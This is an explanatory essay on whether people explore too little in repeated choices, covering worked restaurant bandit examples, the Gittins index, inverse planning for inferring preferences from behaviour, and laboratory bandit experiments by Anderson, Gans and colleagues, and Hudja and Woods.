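# Whether people explore too little, and what a system that learns from their behaviour should infer

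## The value of trying something new, and learning preferences from behaviour

In the study of decision-making, exploration means choosing an option partly to learn from it, and exploitation means choosing whatever already looks best. The two conflict when a person repeatedly makes the same kind of choice and can learn about an option only by taking it, as when shoppers choose brands or doctors choose treatments. Trying an unfamiliar option in these cases offers both an immediate benefit and better choices later. The value of information is economists' term for the expected improvement in later choices that comes from learning something now.

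It is hard to tell from people's behaviour whether they give this gain its proper weight. A person under-explores if she explores less than would maximise her own expected payoff, given her beliefs, her goals and the choices she has left. One possible cause is information neglect, which means giving the value of information too little weight, or none. A diner who has never ordered the fish may dislike fish, may have a good reason to stay with what she knows, or may never have considered what she would learn from ordering it once. The restaurant's till records would look the same in each case.

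The ambiguity has practical consequences because engineers build systems, such as recommendation software, that infer what people want from what they do. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans note that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have proposed this kind of inference as a way for powerful AI systems to learn human values. Any such system has to make assumptions about how behaviour relates to preference, so a mistaken view of how people explore will distort its conclusions about what they want.

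### A diner with two restaurants

A diner wants to eat as many good meals as possible. Her usual restaurant serves her a good meal on 60% of visits, and she has eaten there often enough to be sure of that figure. A new restaurant opens across the road. She knows nothing about it, so she considers every rate of good meals from 0 to 100% equally likely and expects a good meal there 50% of the time. Both restaurants charge the same prices, and neither gets better or worse over time.

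Her situation is a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs in which the chooser sees only the payoff of the option she picks. Her horizon is the number of choices she has left, and so the number that can benefit from new information. If she chooses myopically, she picks the option with the highest expected immediate payoff and ignores what she could learn. She expects a payoff of 60 from the old place and 50 from the new one, so she eats at the old place tonight. Dinner there teaches her nothing about the new place, so she faces the same comparison tomorrow. A myopic diner therefore never tries the new place unless she makes a mistake, however many dinners she has left.

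One meal at the new restaurant would change her estimate of its success rate, θ. A good meal is more likely when θ is high, so Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each possible θ by θ. Her belief, initially uniform, then has density 2θ and mean 2/3. A bad meal multiplies each weight by 1 − θ instead, and the mean falls to 1/3. In general, after s good meals and f bad ones, she expects the next to be good with probability (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

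The best plan can then be found by backward induction, which starts with the last choice, when learning can no longer help, and uses that solution to solve the choice before it. Averbeck (2015), in *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, computes optimal choices this way and also uses the example of a familiar and a novel restaurant. He splits each option's value into an immediate expected value and a future value, and on the last trial there is only the immediate value.

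Suppose the diner has 3 visits left and spends one at the new place.

If the meal is good, she has 2 visits left and expects 2/3 from her next meal at the new place. If that second meal is also good, which has probability 2/3, her estimate rises to 3/4 and she returns for the last visit. If it is bad, which has probability 1/3, her estimate drops to 1/2 and she spends the last visit at the old place for 0.6. Her expected total from going again is 2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 0.6) ≈ 1.367, which is more than the 1.2 she would get from two visits to the old place.

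If the first meal is bad, she expects only 1/3 per visit from the new place, so she does best to go back to the old one for both remaining visits, which are worth 1.2 in total.

Each case has probability one half, and the first visit yields 0.5 good meals on average. Trying the new place first is therefore worth 0.5 + (0.5 × 1.367) + (0.5 × 1.2) = 1.783 good meals. Staying put is worth slightly more, 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so she should stay.

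With 4 visits, she has 3 left after a good first meal at the new place, and eating there again is worth 2/3 + (2/3 × 1.5) + (1/3 × 1.2) = 2.067. The 1.5 is the value of two more visits after two good meals, and the 1.2 is the value of two visits to the old place after one good meal and one bad. After a bad first meal, she goes back to the old place for 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Trying the new place first is therefore worth 0.5 + (0.5 × 2.067) + (0.5 × 1.8) = 2.433, compared with 2.4 for staying at the old one. The extra visit changes the best plan to starting at the new restaurant, even though it looks worse.

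| Visits left | Old place every time | New place first, best choices afterwards | Gain on later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.087 | 0.187 |

The last column is the value of information, measured against eating at the old place throughout. In every row, she gives up 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 of a good meal on her first visit to the new place. With more dinners left, she can use what she learns more often, so the information is worth more. In Averbeck's two-option example, the bonus for the less familiar option also grows as the horizon lengthens. The essay *an exploration of exploitation bias*, on the forum LessWrong, applies this to a student at Princeton with perhaps 200 restaurant meals ahead, who should sample widely at the start, then drift towards the favourites, and stop experimenting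 near the end.

The value of trying the new place depends on the diner's uncertainty as well as on how many visits she has left. If she knew for certain that it succeeds on exactly half of all visits, she should never go, whether she had 4 visits left or 4,000. The visit is worthwhile because she is unsure of the success rate, which could be above 60%. Averbeck shows this with two options that both have an expected success rate of 50%. A chooser has tried one of them six times, with three successes, and has never tried the other. The untried option is worth more because its true success rate could lie in a wider range.

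She must also be able to change her mind. Suppose that with 4 visits left she may try the new place once, but must then commit to one place for the other three. Those three visits would be worth 3 × 2/3 = 2 after a good first meal and 1.8 after a bad one, so the plan is worth 0.5 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.4, the same as never trying the new place. The whole advantage of 0.033 comes from being able to return to the familiar place if the new one disappoints her after a good first meal.

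She also does better by trying the new place tonight than by waiting. With 5 visits left, eating at the old place tonight and trying the new one tomorrow yields 0.6 + 2.433 = 3.033. Trying the new one tonight yields 3.087, because she can use what she learns for one more dinner.

These margins are small, and the plan that is better on average often turns out worse than staying. With 4 visits left, half of all diners who follow it get a bad first meal and go back. They can expect 1.8 good meals in total, compared with 2.4 if they had stayed. The other half can expect 3.067. A diner who neglects information over such a short run loses about 1.4% of her good meals on average, which she would struggle to notice.

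Over a long run the loss is larger. With very many visits she can find out the new restaurant's true rate almost exactly, at a cost that becomes negligible when spread over all her dinners, and then eat at whichever place is better. There is a 40% chance that the new rate exceeds 0.6. If it does, it lies somewhere between 0.6 and 1, and so on average 0.2 above the old one. The gain therefore approaches 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 good meals a visit, or one extra good meal in every twelve or thirteen dinners. The myopic diner gives up that gain. (In the other 60% of cases she was right to stay, by luck, since she never learns which case is hers.)

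### The Gittins index

Backward induction quickly becomes unwieldy. With ten untried restaurants, the diner would have to track every combination of good and bad meals at all ten. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that a large class of these problems can be solved much more simply, by giving each option a score that depends on that option alone and always choosing the option with the highest score. This score is now called the Gittins index. Scully and Terenin's (2025) tutorial, *The Gittins Index*, describes the idea behind it as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

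Their opening example has closed boxes with a fee for opening each. One box costs 1 to open and holds 14 or nothing, with equal chances. Another also costs 1 and holds 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise nothing. The chooser already has an open box worth 10, may open as many others as she likes, and at the end keeps the contents of one. Each closed box has a threshold G, the size of the prize in hand at which opening the box stops being worth the fee. For the 14-or-nothing box, ½ × (14 − G) = 1, so G is 12. For the 18-or-nothing box, ⅕ × (18 − G) = 1, so G is 13. She should therefore open the 18-or-nothing box first, even though its average contents are far lower. Calculating the average result of each order confirms this. Opening the 18-or-nothing box first, and the other only if it is empty, yields 11.4 after fees, while the reverse order yields 11.3. A chooser who looks just one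 step ahead would wrongly start with the 14-or-nothing box, because it offers the larger expected improvement if she opens only one.

For a bandit problem that runs on indefinitely, let each visit count for γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. (One reading is that after every visit there is a probability 1 − γ that it was the last.) If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the payoffs from using the option repeatedly, its index is

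G = the maximum, over stopping rules τ, of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] ÷ E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)]

A stopping rule sets when the diner gives up on the option, such as "leave after the first bad meal", and must allow at least one try. The numerator is the discounted number of good meals up to that point, and the denominator is the discounted number of visits. The index is the best average payoff per visit that an option can offer to someone free to walk away from it. It also equals the success rate at which a perfectly familiar restaurant would leave the diner indifferent between eating there for good and trying the uncertain place first. Scully and Terenin use a single payment as the certain alternative, and spreading that payment evenly over all future visits gives the version here.

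The old restaurant has an index of 0.6, since there is nothing to discover about it. For the new one, take γ = 0.9 and a crude rule of leaving for good if the first meal is bad and otherwise staying forever. All visits after the first have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The numerator is 0.5 + (½ × ⅔ × 9) = 3.5 and the denominator is 1 + (½ × 9) = 5.5, which gives 0.636. The index is the maximum over all rules, so it is at least 0.636, and the new restaurant ranks above the old one despite its lower expected success rate. With γ = 0.5, the ranking reverses. All later visits together then weigh as much as one visit today, so even learning everything about the new restaurant from a single meal would add only 0.08, less than the expected 0.1 lost by eating that meal there instead of at the old one.

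Scully and Terenin set out conditions under which choosing the highest index is optimal. The chooser works on one option at a time, and only the option she picks changes. The options are independent, so eating at one restaurant gives her no information about another. She knows the probabilities, which for the diner means having a definite prior over success rates, and she wants to maximise her expected total payoff. Finally, either γ is below 1 and the payoffs are bounded, or every option is certain to finish eventually and the expected sum of the absolute values of its payoffs is finite.

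Real choices easily break these conditions. For example, two branches of one restaurant chain are not independent. Scully and Terenin call their optimality theorem "rather fragile", although they also show that the index often performs well where the theorem does not apply. A fixed number of visits also breaks the conditions, because each visit to one restaurant leaves fewer visits for all of them. That is why the table above needed backward induction, and why researchers who give people a known number of choices in the laboratory have to compute the best strategy the same way. Even in the basic case of unknown success rates with discounting, anyone calculating the index has to approximate it.

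### From behaviour back to preferences

When people plan, they choose actions based on their goals and beliefs. Inverse planning infers the goals and beliefs that would best explain a person's choices. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed it as an account of how people make sense of one another. Its best-known form in computer science is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a description of an environment and a record of someone's actions there, and infers the reward function, which is how much the person values each outcome. The person whose behaviour the program learns from is called the demonstrator.

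The inference is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(goals, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(actions | goals, beliefs) × P(goals, beliefs)

The left side is the probability of each combination of goals and beliefs given the actions the observer has seen, which is what she wants to know. The middle factor is the likelihood, or how probable these actions would be for someone with those goals and beliefs. The last factor is the prior, or how plausible each combination was before she saw the actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the observer still has to scale the results so that they sum to one.

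Baker and his co-authors tested a simpler version, with goals alone, on people watching a dot travel through a maze towards one of three marked places. The wall in its way was solid in one layout and had a gap in another. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the place that the gap gave quick access to. The model made the same judgement, because under its assumptions a dot heading there would be unlikely to take the detour. In the experiment where participants judged the dot's goal at an earlier moment, the best version of the model correlated with their average ratings at 0.95. A crude rule based only on the dot's latest movement reached 0.91, so much of how people judge goals in these mazes can be explained without an elaborate theory.

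A more serious limit here is that the dot could see the entire maze, so it had nothing to explore. The formula needs to include beliefs before it can handle the diner, and later work added them. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) modelled how observers attribute beliefs and desires jointly, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added what the person could perceive.

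The likelihood also needs some tolerance for error. If the model assumed a perfect chooser, one absent-minded evening would rule out every hypothesis under which that evening was a mistake. The usual remedy is Boltzmann choice, a model in which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a) = exp(α × EU(a)) ÷ Σ exp(α × EU(a′))

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of option a, and the sum runs over all the options a′. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use this rule in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* and call α the noise parameter. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows without limit, the probability that she takes the best option approaches 1. Suppose a good meal is worth one unit of utility and the diner considers only tonight's meal, so the restaurants differ by 0.1 in expected utility. With α = 10 she picks the old restaurant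 73% of the time, and with α = 50 more than 99% of the time. A myopic diner whose choices are noisy will therefore sometimes go to the new restaurant without intending to learn anything.

### What she expects to like and what she would like

Inverse planning recovers, at best, what produced the behaviour. The diner's behaviour comes from her wish for good meals and her belief that the new restaurant could be anything from dreadful to perfect. How often the restaurant would actually please her can't affect what she does before her first visit, so inverse planning can't recover it from that behaviour.

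Suppose the true rate for her is 90%. This is her experienced liking, or what she would find after eating there for a while. Her expected liking is still 50%, because it depends on what she knows, and she knows nothing about the place. If the true rate were 10%, she would have the same expectation and make the same choice. Her staying away is equally probable in both cases, so an observer cannot use it to tell which rate is true.

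In one such example from Evans and colleagues, a walker in a small grid of streets takes a roundabout route, and one of the places to eat, a noodle shop, is closed. If she believed the shop was open, the route is good evidence that she likes noodles, because she seems to have been heading there. If she did not believe it was open, the route is equally probable whether or not she likes noodles, so an observer learns nothing about her taste for them. Steinhardt and Evans warn more generally that an observer who overestimates what a person knows may conclude that she does not value an outcome, when she only lacked the information to reach it. In their example, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a program that assumed she knew the opening hours would have to conclude that she wanted the walk.

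Expectation and experience usually have some connection. If the diner has read reviews or eaten at the chef's previous restaurant, her reluctance is indirect evidence about the food. Once she starts going, every meal moves her beliefs towards the true rate, so her return after thirty meals is good evidence of experienced liking. The problem is confined to options that people have rarely or never tried, which are the ones exploration concerns.

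### Why exploration belongs in the likelihood

The term P(actions | goals, beliefs) also depends on how people turn goals and beliefs into choices, which can differ between two people who share both. Evans and colleagues demonstrated the problem with hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overweight immediate rewards, which leads people to abandon their plans when temptation is near. Their simulated agent ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Using a model that allowed for temptation, they estimated a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Using a model without it, they inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and had to attribute part of its behaviour to noise.

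Steinhardt and Evans give a case closer to the diner's, because it also involves something a person keeps not doing. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. They inferred her preferences under the usual assumption that she plans optimally apart from some random noise. After six days of waiting, that model assigned a very high probability to the task not mattering to her. A second model, which allowed for the possibility that she discounts hyperbolically, never assigned this a high probability. Both models received the same observations, but reached different conclusions because their likelihoods differed. Adding random noise had not protected the optimal model, because procrastination pushes every day's choice in the same direction, while noise is supposed to average out.

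Neglecting the value of information would also push choices in one direction. Let w be the weight the diner gives to that value, from 0 for none to 1 for full weight. With 4 visits left, trying the new restaurant loses her 0.1 tonight and gains her 0.133 later, so she values its advantage at −0.1 + 0.133w. This is +0.033 at full weight and −0.1 at zero weight. The sign changes at w = 0.75, so undervaluing information by a little over a quarter is enough to keep her from trying the new restaurant.

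Under Boltzmann choice with α = 10, and assuming for simplicity that she makes her later choices without noise, the probability that she eats at the old place tonight is 0.42 if she gives information its full weight. If she gives it none, the probability is 0.73. Her taste for good food and her beliefs about the new restaurant are the same in both calculations, but the likelihood of the one choice the observer sees differs by a factor of about 1.75. The difference compounds if she is observed on many evenings with long horizons.

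Standard inverse reinforcement learning has no w, since it usually assumes the demonstrator already knows what each option is worth to her. Under that assumption, avoiding the new restaurant is clear evidence that she prefers the old one. A designer who models the demonstrator as still learning must supply w or have the system estimate it along with her goals and beliefs. Without w, P(actions | goals, beliefs) has no definite value for an evening at the old restaurant, so Bayes' rule can't be applied.

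## Laboratory tests against the best possible strategy

An observer can't tell whether a diner explores too little without knowing what she believes, what she wants and how many dinners she has left. Experimenters can control all three in a laboratory. They pay for every success, so participants have a reason to want as many as possible. They explain how the computer sets each option's success rate, so everyone starts with the same beliefs, and they announce either the number of choices or the chance that any given choice is the last. They can then compute the best strategy and compare it with what people do.

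Researchers can judge people by their winnings or by their choices. Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2007) point out that winnings depend partly on luck, while anyone can follow the best procedure whatever their luck, so choices can be the less noisy measure. For example, ranking diners by how many good meals they ate would penalize those who were right to try a new restaurant but had a bad first meal there.

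### Anderson's three experiments

By 2001 economists had some evidence that people looking for jobs or low prices stop too early, perhaps because looking is costly or because they dislike risk. In his Caltech doctoral thesis, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Anderson (2001) asked whether people also undervalue information in bandit problems generally, and if so why. He ran three experiments, each testing a different family of explanations.

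Anderson began with simple choices among uncertain options. In his tasks, as the University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application* describes them, the computer sets an average payoff for each option at the start, never reveals it, and adds new random noise to it each time. A mediocre option can pay well on a lucky round, so people need several tries to tell a good option from a lucky result. Anderson charged nothing for trying an option and kept the spread of payoffs around the average constant. His participants recognised that information had some value, but they still experimented less than was optimal. He concluded that neither search costs nor ordinary risk was the main cause, since neither could have deterred them in these tasks.

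For the next experiment he asked people to report their Gittins indexes, the scores that combine an option's payoff with its information value. Reported indexes reveal more than choices do. With later visits discounted at γ = 0.9, as before, the new restaurant's index is at least 0.636. A diner who picks the old place, at 0.6, reveals only that she puts the new one below 0.6. If she reports an index of 0.55 for the new one, the observer also learns that her estimate is at least 0.086 too low.

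Anderson used the reports to test hyperbolic discounting, which could make the diner keep putting off the new restaurant for the better meal she expects at the old one. In the model he tested, each person's bias towards the present is fixed. His participants' reports showed a bias that changed over time, so he rejected hyperbolic discounting as the primary explanation too.

The last experiment (Anderson, 2012) tested for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds beyond any dislike of risk with known odds. Participants faced six bandit problems with two options each. They again reported indexes, and also stated how much they would pay to learn an option's true average. The reported indexes were significantly lower than optimal, and the offers to pay for information were significantly higher.

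### Why people might avoid the unknown and overpay to learn about it

Low indexes alone would fit almost any account of under-exploration. The high payments count against the idea that people neglect information, because people who did so should pay too little for it.

Suppose the diner's old restaurant has closed and a second newcomer has opened, and she knows as little about it as about the first. She has one dinner left. Without help, her chance of a good meal is 0.5. If a reliable guide told her both success rates, she would go to the better restaurant, whose rate is 2/3 on average. The guide is therefore worth 0.167 of a good meal. If she gave information half its proper weight, she would value the guide at 0.083 of a good meal, and if she gave it no weight, she would value the guide at zero.

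Now let her be ambiguity averse, so that eating somewhere with an unknown success rate bothers her as much as losing 0.1 of a good meal. Her uninformed dinner is worth only 0.4 to her. With the guide it is still worth 2/3, since she knows the rate before she sits down. She would pay up to 0.267, more than the guide is worth to someone who doesn't mind unknown odds. (This assumes that she minds eating under unknown odds but does not mind waiting to hear what the guide will say.)

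The same dislike makes her worse at exploring. In the original example, with the old place open and 4 visits left, trying the new restaurant first is better by 0.033 of a good meal. A discomfort of 0.1 on the first visit is enough to cancel that advantage. The guide removes the uncertainty before she eats, but exploring means eating there before she knows the odds.

Anderson found this combination of low indexes and overpayment for information inconsistent with hyperbolic discounting, risk aversion and quantal response, which is noisy choice of the Boltzmann kind. It also counts against complete neglect, since people who overpay for information are not indifferent to it. They may still neglect it in a milder way, recognising information when it is sold by itself but overlooking it when it comes with something else, such as a meal. That would explain the low indexes, but the overpayment would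 need a separate cause.

One result does not fit ambiguity aversion. If people dislike uncertainty about an option's average, their errors should grow when the average is more uncertain. But when Anderson made small changes to the mean and variance of the starting beliefs, the errors did not respond and varied only with the horizon. This does not refute ambiguity aversion, because the changes may have been too small to have a detectable effect. Still, given this result, Anderson named mental shortcuts as a likely cause alongside ambiguity aversion.

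A shortcut could easily produce errors that depend on the horizon. For the diner, the value of information rises from 0.033 with 2 visits left to 0.187 with 5. If she gave every new restaurant the same novelty bonus, say 0.1, she would overvalue information with 2 visits left and undervalue it with 5. But that rule would not make her overpay a guide, so neither explanation covers everything Anderson found. Even if ambiguity aversion is the main cause, that would not settle whether it is a mistake or a taste she is entitled to.

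### Other evidence that people undervalue information

Gans, Knox and Croson (2007), in *Simple Models of Discrete Choice and Their Performance in Bandit Experiments*, found only four earlier studies of how people choose in bandit problems, including Anderson's. Two others, by Horowitz (1973) and by Meyer and Shi (1995), had similar results. According to Gans and his co-authors, participants in both studies updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires but chose more myopically than they should have. Horowitz also found that people sampled inferior options too often. The same odd-sounding combination of too much myopia and too much time spent on bad options appeared again almost fifty years later.

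Banks, Olson and Porter (1997) ran the fourth study, and reviewers have interpreted it differently. They varied the starting beliefs so that choosing myopically was optimal in some problems and not in others. Gans and colleagues describe the behaviour as consistent with the optimal predictions, but Hudja and Woods (2024), in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*, report that Banks and his co-authors found no effect on exploration from changing either the discount rate or the value of information. They add that the design made it difficult to measure how willing people were to explore. The null result is therefore weak evidence that people ignore information.

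Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, studied a much shorter version of the problem with two players. Each player chooses twice between a safe payment and a risky option with an unknown success rate. Both see the outcome of any risky choice, so one can learn from the other's risky choices without taking the risk. The safe payment differs between the players, and each knows the other's.

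In the diner's version of the problem, there are two dinners and a friend. Suppose first that she is alone and her usual restaurant succeeds at rate S. If she tries the new place first, she can expect 0.5 + ½S + (½ × ⅔) good dinners, because she returns to the new place after a good meal and goes back to the old one after a bad meal. If she stays with her usual restaurant, she can expect 2S. The two options are equal at S = 5/9, or about 0.556. Her usual restaurant succeeds at a rate of 0.6, so when she is alone with two dinners left, she should stay there.

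If her friend is going to the new restaurant tonight and will report back, she will get one observation without going, and her own visit would add only a second. The same kind of calculation shows that she should go too only if her usual place's success rate is below about 0.483. Even if it succeeded only 49% of the time, slightly less than she expects of the new one, she would do better to let her friend go first. When the usual place's rate is between 0.483 and 0.556, she should try the new restaurant only if her friend doesn't.

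The players in the experiment seem to have understood much of this. When only one player took the risk in the first period, at least 96% of the time it was the one the theory predicted. But Boyce and colleagues concluded from the errors in first-period choices that players undervalued information. Players left the risk to the other player more often than predicted when they should have taken it themselves, and less often than predicted when they should have left it to the other. Random variation in their choices would also produce errors in both directions, so undervaluation may not explain all of them. Players also tended to repeat their first choice in the second period.

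Experiments on search suggest that undervaluing information doesn't fully explain people's behaviour either. Zwick and colleagues (2003), in *Consumer Sequential Search*, found that people searched too little when another look was free and too much when it cost money. Someone who only undervalued information would search too little in both cases.

### Simple rules fit better than the optimum

Gans and his co-authors wanted to know which rule people follow, as well as how far they fall short. They had participants choose repeatedly between two options with unknown success rates and compared each person's choices with the predictions of six models. The first three were the Gittins index, its myopic counterpart, and a simpler version of that counterpart in which people sort options only into good and bad. The other three were a myopic rule that uses only the last few outcomes, a rule that keeps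 a running average, and a "hot hand" rule, in which people stay with an option until it fails some number of times in a row.

The Gittins index fitted worst, while some of the simplest rules did best. Different rules fitted substantial groups of participants, and no single model fitted everyone. These results describe how people decide, but they don't by themselves show that people explore too little. For example, someone who stops going to a restaurant after two bad meals in a row might be giving up too early or too late, depending on what else is available.

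Participants in the experiment also received inaccurate information, which matters for any comparison with the best strategy. They were told at the start of each problem that each option had already succeeded in two of three trials. Someone who began by considering every success rate equally likely would then expect a success rate of 60% from both. But a participant who notices that the options don't behave as described may stop believing the instructions. If she does, the experimenter no longer knows her beliefs and can't compute the best strategy for her.

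Hudja and Woods (2025), in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, make this criticism and find related problems in the other early studies. Horowitz did not tell participants how he had generated the options. In a task with four options, Anderson drew payoffs from a different distribution than he had led participants to expect. For their problem with two unknown options, Banks and his co-authors used a special case in which the optimal chooser is always myopic, so it could not test whether people explore enough. Hudja and Woods set out to run the standard problem with accurate instructions.

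### Boxes of red and blue tickets

They recruited 215 American college students aged 18 to 27 through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant saw two or three boxes on a screen, with 1,000 tickets in every box. The computer had picked the number of red tickets in each box, with every number from 0 to 1,000 equally likely. A red ticket paid 50 cents and a blue one nothing, and each ticket went back into its box after the draw. Participants knew all this, so they should have started with the same beliefs about every box as the diner has about the new restaurant. The screen kept a running count of the red and blue tickets drawn from each box, so nobody had to rely on memory.

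The four treatments varied the number of boxes, two or three, and how each problem ended. Problems either lasted exactly 25 draws or had a 4% chance of ending after each draw, which also comes to 25 draws on average. Each participant played 30 problems under one treatment. Hudja and Woods found the best strategy by backward induction for the fixed-length problems and used very close approximations to the Gittins index for the others. They then simulated a million problems for each treatment to find out how an optimal player would behave.

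They measured three rates, leaving out the first draw of each problem. The experimentation rate is how often a person passes over the box with the highest expected immediate payoff, when the boxes differ in expected payoff. The switching rate is how often she picks a different box from last time. The best-box rate is how often she picks the box that actually has the most red tickets.

| Treatment | Experimentation: optimal / observed | Switching: optimal / observed | Best box: optimal / observed |
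|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes, random end | 3% / 18% | 11% / 12% | 82% / 73% |
| Three boxes, random end | 6% / 25% | 13% / 17% | 72% / 63% |
| Two boxes, 25 draws | 3% / 19% | 13% / 15% | 80% / 70% |
| Three boxes, 25 draws | 6% / 30% | 14% / 20% | 69% / 59% |

An optimal player seldom needs to experiment in these problems, because boxes often have quite different contents and a few draws are enough to tell them apart. The participants experimented about four to six times as often but found the best box less often in every treatment. They switched boxes about as often as was optimal with two boxes and significantly more often with three.

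Participants experimented less in later draws, as an optimal player would. In the treatment with two boxes and a random end, the experimentation rate was 26% in draws 2–10 and 13% after draw 25, compared with 5% and 2% for an optimal player. Participants also chose the best box more often as each problem went on.

By the experimentation rate, then, people explore too much. Hudja and Woods looked separately at ties, where two boxes have the same expected payoff but the person knows less about one of them. Suppose one box has produced one red ticket and one blue, and the other three of each. Both have an expected success rate of one half. Another red ticket would raise the estimate to 0.6 for the less known box, but only to about 0.56 for the better known one. The less known box is therefore the better choice, as in Averbeck's example, and an optimal player always picks it, except on the last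 draw.

In the two-box treatments, participants who had last used the better known box switched to the less known one less than 20% of the time. Someone choosing at random would have picked it half the time. Participants behaved similarly with three boxes.

### How people can experiment more and still learn less

The experimentation rate counts every choice of an option with a lower expected payoff, whatever the reason. This includes choices people make to learn, but also slips and cases where people stay with a box out of habit after its record has become worse than the other's. Because an optimal player experiments only 3% of the time with two boxes, errors can raise the rate much more than they can lower it.

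Occasional lapses of attention would not explain the gap. Hudja and Woods calculated that participants who otherwise played optimally would have had to choose at random on 33% to 42% of draws, depending on the treatment. Their data suggest that the noise was more selective than this. Participants were also more likely to pick a box if they had picked it last time, even after allowing for the number of successes and failures from each box. Depending on the treatment, they switched boxes after 21% to 37% of blue tickets and after 6% to 10% of red tickets, although an optimal player never switches after a success in these problems.

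Hudja and Woods built this tendency into two strategies. In the one they call "biased myopic", people compare expected immediate payoffs noisily, as in Boltzmann choice, but the option they chose last gets an advantage. With two options, the probability of staying is

P(stay) = exp(α(V₁ + b)) ÷ [exp(α(V₁ + b)) + exp(α(V₂ − k))]

V₁ is the expected payoff of the option chosen last, and V₂ is the expected payoff of the other option. The penalty k makes switching less attractive, and the bonus b applies only if the last outcome was a success. As before, α sets the amount of noise.

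The earlier example of the diner with two unfamiliar restaurants shows how the strategy can produce both results. Let α = 10 and k = 0.15 (values chosen only for illustration). She has eaten at one restaurant three times, with one good meal followed by two bad ones, so she expects 0.4 from it. She has never tried the other and expects 0.5. The untried place has the higher expected payoff by 0.1, but the penalty favours the familiar one by 0.15, so she goes back to the familiar place with probability 0.62. Hudja and Woods's measure counts each return as experimentation because she has passed over the option with the higher expected payoff, even though the restaurant she is learning about is the one she already knows better.

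Suppose that she has had three good and three bad meals at the familiar restaurant, the last one bad. The two restaurants are tied at 0.5, and she tries the unfamiliar one with probability 0.18, compared with 0.5 without the penalty. The same diner therefore makes many non-myopic choices but rarely picks the less known option in a tie. The formula gives no weight to what she could learn.

The result on ties does not show that people dislike the unknown, either. In the cases Hudja and Woods counted, choosing the less known box meant switching, and participants with two boxes switched on only 12% to 15% of all draws. A general reluctance to switch would be enough to explain the low figure. The result does rule out a pull towards the less known option strong enough to overcome that reluctance most of the time.

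### The strategies that fitted best

In the other new strategy, "biased reinforcement learning", people do not calculate expected payoffs with Bayes' rule. Each option has a running score V, and after a payoff R the score of the chosen option moves part of the way towards it:

new V = (1 − a) × old V + a × R

The learning rate a lies between 0 and 1. If V is 0.5 and a is 0.2, a good meal (R = 1) raises the score to 0.6 and a bad one (R = 0) lowers it to 0.4. Recent meals count for more than old ones. The diner then chooses noisily between the scores, again with a penalty for switching. A score of 0.5 affects her choices in the same way whether it comes from two meals or fifty, so this diner cannot favour a restaurant for being less familiar.

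Hudja and Woods fitted a range of strategies to each participant's choices, with a statistical penalty for those with more adjustable parameters. Among strategies that normally dictate one choice, with an allowance for random errors, the optimal strategy best described only 2 of the 215 participants. Strategies of never switching, or of switching only after a run of failures, fitted far more of them.

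When Hudja and Woods added established strategies that include chance, a rule called probabilistic win-stay lose-shift best described about half of the participants. Under this rule, a person switches with one fixed probability after a success and another after a failure. But the rule could not be quite right, because people became less likely to switch as a problem went on, whatever the last outcome. When the two biased strategies were added to the comparison, they best described 168 of the 215 participants, with 91 best described by biased reinforcement learning and 77 by biased myopic choice.

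Hudja and Woods designed the biased strategies to match existing data, so the good fit to that data could be misleading. They therefore ran a new treatment with new participants, and the biased strategies again fitted most of them best. Hudja and Woods also adapted some successful learning models from other fields, but these did no better than the biased strategies.

It is less certain that people place no value on learning. Very few of the strategies compared respond to how much remains unknown about an option. The optimal strategy does, and so does Thompson sampling, in which a person draws a possible success rate for each option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Neither fitted more than a handful of people. But Hudja and Woods did not test a model of someone who chooses somewhat randomly, is reluctant to switch and also gives a modest bonus to less known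 options. Psychologists use models with such a bonus to separate directed from random exploration, and the people studied could have given less known options a small bonus without appearing to choose optimally.

### The amount of exploration and its aim

In laboratory tests, whether people choose unfamiliar or inferior-looking options too rarely depends on the problem. In their survey, Hudja and Woods report that people tend to explore too little when they have one unknown option and one known one, as the diner does, and too much when they have several unknown options. In one of their own experiments, which was of the first kind, participants chose between a safe payment and a risky option that might be worthless, and had to decide how long to keep trying the risky option when it paid nothing. They responded to changes in the value of exploring but gave up earlier than the theory predicts.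 Hudja and Woods suggest that participants may have had mistaken beliefs about exploration.

They offer two ways to reconcile the results. People may value exploration differently in different settings, or they may undervalue it everywhere while something else raises the number of exploratory-looking choices when there are several unknown options. The evidence from ties favours the second explanation. If people valued information highly in those problems, they should choose the less known box when doing so sacrifices nothing, but they mostly don't.

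That reading also makes sense of Horowitz's finding that people were too myopic yet sampled inferior options too often. Anderson's results are harder to reconcile with it, because his participants experimented too little even with several unknown options. His payoffs were noisier than red and blue tickets, so an optimal player may have needed to experiment more, making it easier for participants to do too little. The mismatch between his instructions and his payoffs may also have contributed. His reported indexes, which measure how people value an unknown option more directly than a count of their choices does, were too low.

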